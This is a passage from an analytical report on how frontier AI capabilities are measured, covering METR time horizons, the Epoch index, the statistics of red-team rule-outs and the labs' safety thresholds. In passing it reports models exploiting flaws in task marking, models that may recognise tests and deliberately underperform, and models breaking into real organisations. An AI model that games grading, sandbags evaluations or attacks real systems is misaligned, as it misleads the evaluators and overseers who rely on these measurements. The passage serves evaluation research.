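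Success rates raise the same problem. The research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one. That is weak evidence of danger to any particular company, but a criminal willing to rob any company would count one success in one run. Dividing the six runs that Anthropic first reported by the 141,006 it reviewed would not measure the models' skill, because in most of the other runs the models were not trying to attack real organizations.

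Whether an attack meets a threshold can depend heavily on the threshold's wording. A model reaches Meta's first cyber threshold by compromising, automatically and from start to finish, a corporate-scale environment that follows best practice, for example by being fully patched. Muse Spark did break into a company, but Meta would not give further details, according to WUWM. Without knowing how well protected the company was or how far the model got, outsiders can't tell whether the event met the threshold. The HAWK attack is strong evidence that a model can find flaws that experts have missed, but it would not by itself meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, since HAWK protected no real system.

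Anthropic used the break-ins mainly as evidence about how its models tend to behave. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it cited the recent incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence of a different kind of case, in which criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real attacks. These cases show what people achieve with a model's help, but usually not what they could have done alone.

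Evaluators can avoid some of these disputes by including real defences in a test and deciding in advance what counts as success. AISI has tried part of this on a copy of its own computer systems, with the same detection tools and defences. Every model it used found weaknesses worth fixing.

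## Time horizons and capability indexes: scales built from many tests

When models solve almost everything in a test, as they now do with many hacking puzzles, evaluators replace it with a harder one. They then can't directly compare an old model's score on the first test with a new model's score on the second. Two research organizations, METR and Epoch AI, address this by combining results from many tasks or tests into one scale. METR expresses a model's ability as a length of time, and Epoch expresses it in points. People cite both scales when they argue about how soon AI could become dangerous.

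### METR's time horizon

METR's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new problem.

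In the first part of 2026, METR used a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people seconds and the longest about 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result. To time a task, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as quickly as they can, usually collecting about four attempts. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no usable timings for 29 percent of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates instead.

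Each model attempts every task six times. METR's staff check for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the marking, and rescore them. METR then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's results. When t equals h, p is one half. Because of the logarithms, only the ratio of t to h matters, so doubling the task length from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as doubling it from ten hours to twenty.

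Suppose that a model has an h of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than an hour, so the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(1.2)), or about 23 percent. Its chance rises to 80 percent on tasks about 2.3 doublings shorter than an hour, or about 12 minutes, and to 99 percent on tasks that take a person about 18 seconds. Someone who wants to leave the model unsupervised would care more about the 12 minutes and the 18 seconds than about the hour. METR publishes 80 percent horizons but not 99 percent ones, because measuring those would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

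### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. METR's curve specifically assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian checked this assumption by fitting the shape of the relationship to METR's results for 26 models. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that went from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 had therefore improved much less than one that went from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the two improvements look the same size on METR's chart.

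Tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty. METR then put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. If the fitted curve gave the right probability for every task, a model's repeated attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail about 60 percent of the time. They actually do so 83 percent of the time, so much of what makes a task hard for a model doesn't depend on how long it takes a person.

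Outside software, the connection between how long a task takes humans and whether models succeed at it can be even weaker. METR found little correlation when it tried the method on questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite another group that found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks.

The human timings also contain errors. METR treats the length of each task as exact, even when it is based on only two or three people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because the people who gave up or got the task wrong would have needed longer. An error as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate is much more reliable, as the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version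 of the analysis. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, all the horizons are too, and the trend is unaffected. The errors would not cancel out if METR had given the hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

### Changing the tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 by adding 73 tasks and removing 15. It also revised 53 tasks, then re-estimated some models' time horizons. The table gives several of the results in minutes.

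| Model | Old set | New set | 95% range, new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

When METR changed its set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent and GPT-4's fell by 35 percent, though the models themselves had not changed. Progress therefore looked faster, with the best models' horizons doubling every 131 days since 2023 on the new set, compared with every 165 days on the old one. METR also switched to different testing software at the same time, but three models that took the new tasks with both programs each got almost the same horizon with either one, so the change in tasks was mainly responsible.

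METR thought the new set of tasks was better and justified "this slight change in the quantity being estimated". Bridgman would have agreed that the quantity had changed, because on the strict view a new set of tasks defines a new time horizon. To treat the old and new time horizons as estimates of nearly the same quantity, METR has to assume that both sets sample the same kind of work. It acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks and needed to define more clearly what they were a sample of.

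Readers of the chart usually have a broader kind of work in mind. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can mark them, whereas most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and a lot of background knowledge. METR therefore compares a two-hour horizon to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, not to what someone who already knows the project could do. METR found in its original study that models did worse on messier tasks, and in later work that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. Horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but from different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model could have a horizon of a day in programming and only a few minutes in some other job.

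### Beyond the longest tasks

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. When a model solves nearly all the tasks, the results give little information about the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. Its estimated horizon depends heavily on a few results and on how METR fits the curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) notes that METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to about 12.0 after correcting a mistake in its fitting. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes to be illegitimate.

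METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. The formula can still produce a horizon of 40 or 400 hours, but that extends the fitted line past the evidence, as Wedgwood did with his clay. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same pattern as shorter ones. Difficulty might level off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise more steeply, and someone who assumed a straight line would miss either change.

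METR has relied on other evidence for the newest models. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It based this judgement mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on what Anthropic disclosed in a questionnaire and an interview. METR was uncertain, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

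METR published new results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* as evidence that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The new results cover much longer tasks, but METR estimated how long people would take on them. Timing people would be expensive, since four attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of professional work.

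METR also added tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week therefore describes what GPT-6 Astra can do when a program can check the answer, and is much weaker evidence of how well it can do research that requires choosing a good question.

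### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), does without human timings. It merges the results of many benchmarks using item response theory, the method from psychology that Jo and Wilson applied to single questions. In Epoch's version a whole benchmark takes the place of a question. Ho, Denain and colleagues described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They predict a model's score on a benchmark as

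score = σ(a(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Models don't all have to take the same tests. If an old model and a middling one have both taken an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new one have both taken a hard benchmark, the middling model's results connect the other two.

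Only the difference between C and D affects the predictions, so Epoch could choose the zero point and the size of a point freely. It set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, above GPT-6 Astra's previous high of 169. A week later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 5 points equals about four months of progress.

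The effect of a 5-point gap on a test score depends on the test. On an invented benchmark with an a of 0.1, if the weaker model scores 50 percent, the formula predicts about 62 percent for the stronger one. On an easier benchmark with the same a, where the weaker model scores 95 percent, it predicts only 97 percent. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so the gap doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 is 3 percent more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Nor does it mean that Fable 5.2 is better at everything, because a single number can't show that a model is stronger at mathematics and weaker at programming.

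Going from 169 to 174 is also not necessarily as big an improvement as going from 130 to 135. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about big leaps or steady progress need an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, just as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Lewis thinks that no measure of AI capability has this property. Perrier states the underlying requirement that relations between numbers on a scale should match relations between the things measured. What it means for one model to be at least as capable as another is fairly clear, at least on a given set of tests, but what would make two improvements equal is much less clear.

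Epoch's formula provides a partial answer, because equal steps in C change the odds of success on a given benchmark by equal factors. But this regularity follows from the choice of σ. If someone stretched the upper half of the scale for both models and benchmarks, then adjusted the curves to match, every predicted score would stay the same.

### Difficulty without a theory

Voudouris and colleagues object to item response theory when it estimates difficulty only from models' performance. A benchmark then counts as difficult because many models did badly on it, and a model counts as capable because it did well where others did badly. The estimates leave out the features that make a benchmark hard, and those features are central to the dispositional account. Two benchmarks with the same estimated difficulty may require quite different skills, and nobody can use the scale to write a new test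 of a chosen difficulty.

They also object that the estimates depend on which models are in the analysis. If Epoch adds a much stronger model, the numbers for older models can shift even though those models have not changed.

They don't reject the statistics altogether. Psychologists who study working memory can predict from theory which lists will be hard to remember. For instance, a list is harder when the distracting items are the items to be remembered in a different order. With such a theory, fitting a curve makes the measurement more precise, and a task's difficulty no longer depends only on who failed it.

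The criticism applies much more strongly to Epoch's index than to METR's time horizon. In its original method, METR fits each model's curve separately, so adding a new model doesn't change an old model's horizon. METR could also time people on a task no model has tried and use that time to predict how often GPT-5 would succeed at it, whereas Epoch can't predict any score on a new benchmark until some models have taken it. But human time is only a sign of difficulty, as hours without food were a sign of hunger. A task may take a person all day because it involves a lot of reading or because it needs an unusual idea, and a model might do the reading easily but be unable to come up with the idea.

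Some critics doubt that human time contributes much. *How to game the METR plot* argues that if we assume METR's curve, a model's average accuracy on HCAST, which supplies many of METR's tasks, is enough to predict the trend in horizons. A result from Nguyen and Fithian supports this doubt. Their statistical model gives each AI model a general ability score, similar to Epoch's C. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the horizons Nguyen and Fithian had recalculated themselves. METR may therefore have been measuring something like general ability on its tasks and expressing it in minutes.

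### Whether prediction is enough

Defenders of these scales can reply that the scales make correct predictions. To test this for time horizons, Nguyen and Fithian divided METR's 79 families of tasks into five groups, fitted their curves to four, and predicted the results on the fifth. Human time was a good predictor of success on METR's software tasks overall, and their more flexible curves outperformed METR's straight line on all 12 of their measures of accuracy. Epoch's formula also makes predictions. If a model's other results put it at 170, and other models' results put a benchmark at 160 with an a of 0.1, the model should score about 73 percent on it. If predictions like this usually come true, C contains information about more than the tests a model has already taken.

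This is a good reply to the objection that the numbers are arbitrary, but the tasks that Nguyen and Fithian held back came from the same collection as the rest, and benchmarks tend to resemble one another. Developers train models heavily on problems whose answers a program can check, and most tests consist of such problems. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A scale made from checkable tests would predict results on other checkable tests well whether it measured general ability or the effects of this training. To tell which it measures, researchers need to look at work that a program cannot check.

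Results on real work have been less impressive. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons that forecasters estimated from index scores with figures OpenAI and Google published for work inside their companies. At 80 percent success, the forecasters' horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

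Naam's title goes too far. The companies measured different work, and METR had said that horizons would vary greatly between kinds of work, so the comparison doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks. It does count against using the chart to forecast how much research a model could do inside a company. Successful predictions give a scale meaning for the kinds of task they covered, but applying it to other work requires separate evidence.

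### Connecting a scale to danger

Neither scale measures harm, so relating a score to harm requires a threat model. For a cyberattack, the threat model would have to specify the steps, how long each takes a human expert, and how many failures the attacker can tolerate. Even with these details, the time horizon can produce conflicting estimates. Suppose an attack consists of ten one-hour steps, and a model has a horizon of eight hours with a β of 0.6. Treated as a single ten-hour task, the attack has about a 45 percent chance of success. But the same curve gives the model an 86 percent chance at each one-hour step, so if the steps are independent and all ten must succeed on the first try, its chance is only about 22 percent. As with the self-replication tasks, which estimate is closer depends on whether the model can try again after a failure.

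The connection is more direct for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that one of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the rate of progress. A developer would meet it if overall capabilities were improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI was plausibly the reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's rate of progress on the Epoch index has also roughly doubled.

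A claim that progress has doubled needs the interval scale that Lewis says nobody has. If the best score rises from 140 to 150 in one year and from 150 to 170 in the next, progress has doubled on the index. But if someone halves all the distances above 150 and adjusts the curves to match, the second year also adds 10 points, and the predicted test scores stay the same. Evidence from outside the index, such as how much longer the same research would take without AI, could show which description is better. METR examined other kinds of evidence from inside the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how well it supports the estimate.

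## Anthropic's capability thresholds: ruling a capability out

Anthropic's threshold for AI research specifies no test or score, so the company has to judge for itself whether it has reached that threshold. The policy originally worked differently. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By July 2026 it had revised the policy eight times. For most of this period, Anthropic mainly asked whether it could rule out a capability in a new model. If so, it could release the model without stronger safeguards.

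### A threshold defined by a list of tasks

The 2023 policy contained something close to an operational definition. Anthropic defined early signs of autonomous replication as a 50 percent success rate on a list of tasks in an appendix. A model that reached this score would need the safeguards of the next AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the whole scheme as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

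The list of tasks lasted about a year. In a review of that year, Anthropic reported it had replaced the tasks, which it called placeholders, with others it thought better represented work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It conceded that, on one reading, the policy also required it to amend the text.

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that predefined tests could miss new risks or trigger safeguards well before a model was dangerous, and that the best tests changed too often for the company's board to approve each one. From then on, Anthropic wrote its thresholds in words and required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below them.

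Anthropic made replication a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing but not automatically more safeguards. It had chosen the original threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats. It now thought a model with that level of skill did not need ASL-3.

Anthropic also dropped two numerical rules about how to test. One set aside 1 percent of computing power for elicitation. The other, a safety buffer, let a model pass only if a successor with six times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) would probably still be below the threshold. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish this buffer, and it concluded that nobody could yet make such predictions with confidence.

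The same revision added a threshold for AI research, because a model that sped up AI development could bring on the other dangers before anyone was ready. In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It would reach the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress, which Anthropic took to mean making two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

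These thresholds require different kinds of evidence. A tester could give a model a junior researcher's assignments and see how it does. Testing a model alone could not show that progress had doubled, because progress also depends on how many researchers a company has and how much computing power it buys.

### The decision of May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The company announced that it had not determined whether the model had passed the biological threshold, which concerned helping people with basic technical backgrounds to make weapons. But it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. In one small trial, people using the model had written plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as the plans of people using only the internet.

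Under this rule, Anthropic has to act when it cannot show that a model lacks the capability, whether or not the model has it. Anthropic might be unable to show this because the model has improved, because the tests have become too easy to distinguish a strong model from a weak one, or because the testers have become more cautious. A reader who knows only that Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a model can't tell which of these happened.

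By September 2026 Anthropic was more certain about this threshold. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training to make a known weapon. Anthropic now ruled out the next level of capability instead, judging "with some uncertainty" that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

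### What a clean result proves

A tester who wants to rule out a capability usually relies on failures. Suppose a model fails in all n independent trials. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest success rate that would still produce such a run 5 percent of the time is the 95 percent upper bound, and it comes from solving

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

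After 100 failures, the upper bound on the model's success rate is about 3 percent. At that rate, an attacker who could try 100 times would still have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The number of failures needed to rule out a capability depends on how often a capable model would succeed. If a model with the dangerous skill would succeed in at least a fifth of its attempts, 14 failures in a row are enough, because such a model would produce that result at most about 4 percent of the time. Measuring rare events takes far more trials. A company with millions of users might want to know whether a model gives dangerous help once in 1,000 requests or once in 2,000, since the difference is 500 dangerous answers per million requests.

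Clean results barely distinguish these two rates. After n requests with no dangerous answer, the odds that the higher rate is the true one change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (0.999/0.9995)ⁿ.

With 100 clean requests, the multiplier is 0.95. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of almost 49 percent. Cutting the odds to a tenth takes about 4,600 clean requests.

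Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turns this into a general limit called the "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which one result of a test can change the odds within a fixed budget. Kaur's example is AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. If the true rate of harm is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, a clean result on all 520 multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. If it is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, the same result divides those odds by about 14. AdvBench can therefore provide good evidence about common harms but not about rare ones.

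If testers can run at most 100,000 requests, a clean result can at least halve the odds that the risk is twice the acceptable rate only if that doubled rate is above about 1 in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that help with biological weapons is rarer than that, because hardly anyone has measured the rate. If it is, Kaur thinks evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

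A single dangerous answer can also be hard to interpret, because it can support either the higher or the lower of two possible rates. If the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, one dangerous answer among 520 multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54. If they are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result is evidence for the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five dangerous answers on average.

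Skilled testers can provide much stronger evidence than a list of requests. Suppose a team of expert attackers would break through 90 percent of the time if a model were dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it were acceptably safe. One failed attempt by this team would divide the odds of danger by nine. In the example above, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean requests. If the team would succeed 90 percent of the time against either kind of model, its failure would not change the odds. Kaur concludes that a team's success rate is a poor measure of how informative its results are.

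But Kaur invented these percentages to illustrate the method. To measure them for a real team, someone would need models known to be dangerous and others known to be safe, without relying on the team to determine which are which. Wedgwood had the same problem when he needed a furnace of known temperature to check his clay.

The calculations also assume that the trials are independent. Four thousand rewordings of ten questions provide much less evidence than four thousand different questions, because a model that can't answer one version will probably fail on the others too.

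### What a rule-out assumes

More trials reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. Ruling a capability out also depends on auxiliary premises that no number of trials can establish. The most familiar is that the testers used adequate elicitation. If success under one good set of conditions is enough to show that a model can do something, as Harding and Sharadin argue, then failure under poor conditions shows very little. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. In its revised policy, Anthropic asked testers to match the effort they would expect from real attackers, which requires judging who the attackers are and what resources they have.

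Outside the companies, weak elicitation is common. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 academic papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine and law. Only about a fifth of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. The median paper tested models about 10 points below the best available one on the Epoch index. In the 746 scored papers that stated when the tests took place, the gap was about 3.5 points. Yet roughly half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is a claim about one testing configuration. They did not repeat the tests with better models, so they can't say how many reported failures would disappear.

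A rule-out also requires tasks that represent the danger. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to cover models that can replace scarce experts. To meet the threshold, a model must enable a well-funded team to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts this as the main scenario but worries about considering only that one. A model that made a new weapon possible without replacing a specialist could fail every test built around the specialist's work and still be dangerous.

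Finally, the model has to perform at its best, which it won't do if it recognizes a test and deliberately underperforms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

### Version 3.0 and the move to written reports

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Its main reason, as Williams and Freund explain, was a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on every leading developer, and a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones and lose its chance to do useful safety research. Another reason, more directly relevant to testing, was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could mean very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The thresholds had also turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than Anthropic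 expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards but dropped the commitment to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Stronger measures, such as security that could keep a hostile government from stealing a model's weights, became recommendations for the industry.

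Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of setting fixed requirements for future models. Each report has to cover its models' capabilities, the threat models, the safeguards, and the remaining risk, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. Developers who follow the industry recommendations would have to make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed. It admits that developers may disagree about what a good argument is, and suggests that outside bodies should eventually decide.

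If scores are treated as evidence, a written argument is more suitable than a passing mark. A good Risk Report would state its assumptions and the evidence for each, as Kane recommended for tests. A written argument is harder to check, though. Anyone can see whether 62 percent is more than 50, but finding the weak step in a 186-page report, like the one from August 2026, takes expertise, time and access to the evidence.

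### Judging the AI research threshold

During the same months, Anthropic's tests of AI research ability stopped being enough to show that a model was below the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating a junior researcher. But it added that AI R&D-4 was getting harder to rule out with confidence, and that doing so required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

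One such assessment was a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the first Risk Report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests had since shown that the model lacked important research skills, and because no one had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

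By June, outside tests were also no longer hard enough to set an upper limit on what the model could do. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find a limit. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. Relying partly on earlier trends and a little information from Anthropic, METR concluded that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview.

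The same problem appeared in the August Risk Report. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its remaining measures did not agree well. Mowshowitz compares Mythos 5 with an unreleased internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a capability index, or about a month of progress, but it scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

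By then, Version 3.0 had also replaced AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 with a single threshold based on the higher one. Readers pointed out that "two years of progress in one" might refer either to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities. The difference matters because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each grow threefold in a year, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress would mean making two such years' gains in one year, an 81-fold gain.

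In July Anthropic decided not to count cases where AI merely makes up for a slowdown. Progress has to be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period before AI contributed much. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI tools, and the tools restored it to the old rate. AI would have doubled progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, but this would not count. The company wants to detect the start of a runaway process in which AI improves AI, which it says has been difficult to define in measurable terms.

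Under the current policy, Anthropic would reach the threshold if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a cost within a factor of five. It would also reach the threshold if it were to "observe or expect" a doubling of progress that is plausibly due largely to automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

The public version of the August report put AI's acceleration of research at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that the overall acceleration might plausibly be exceeding 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed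 that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement, since METR's later estimate of the speed-up ranged from about 1.3 to 3. Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July therefore depended mostly on how it handled the uncertainty. "Less than 2" was a fair description of the central estimate, but a reader could easily think it ruled out a speed-up of 2 or more.

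In November, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement, which appeared in an amended prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, not in a Risk Report. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". One day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card stating that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research.

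Acting on a forecast is reasonable because, by the time benchmarks show that progress has sped up, the research that sped it up is months old. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of the prospectus that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. But this forecast is harder for outsiders to examine than a past measurement, because Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how fast it expects them to improve, or when. It also redacted forecasts about future models from METR's published assessment.

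### The thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also write their thresholds in words. The table compares Anthropic's current policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as rewritten in April 2025, and the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025.

| | Biological weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI |
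| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | High: equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add severe expected harm | Could automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost, or has sped up progress substantially from historical rates |

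The biological thresholds are similar, but only OpenAI specifies a year for comparison, 2021. The choice of year affects the verdict because novices today can already get help from free AI models. A new model might add little to the help they already have and still be a great improvement on the tools of 2021.

The AI research thresholds are much further apart. If AI tripled the rate of progress, Anthropic would have met its threshold. OpenAI would not have met its Critical threshold on speed alone, since that requires a factor of five. Whether Google DeepMind had met its threshold would depend on what "substantially" means. If one company has crossed its AI research threshold and another has not, the difference may therefore be due more to the wording of the thresholds than to the models.

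OpenAI and Google DeepMind attach fixed scores to some of their tests. OpenAI calls these scores indicators, and Google DeepMind calls them alert thresholds. A model that reaches one gets a closer examination, and people then decide whether it has the capability. This process resembles Anthropic's 2024 replication checkpoint.

### Who moves the line

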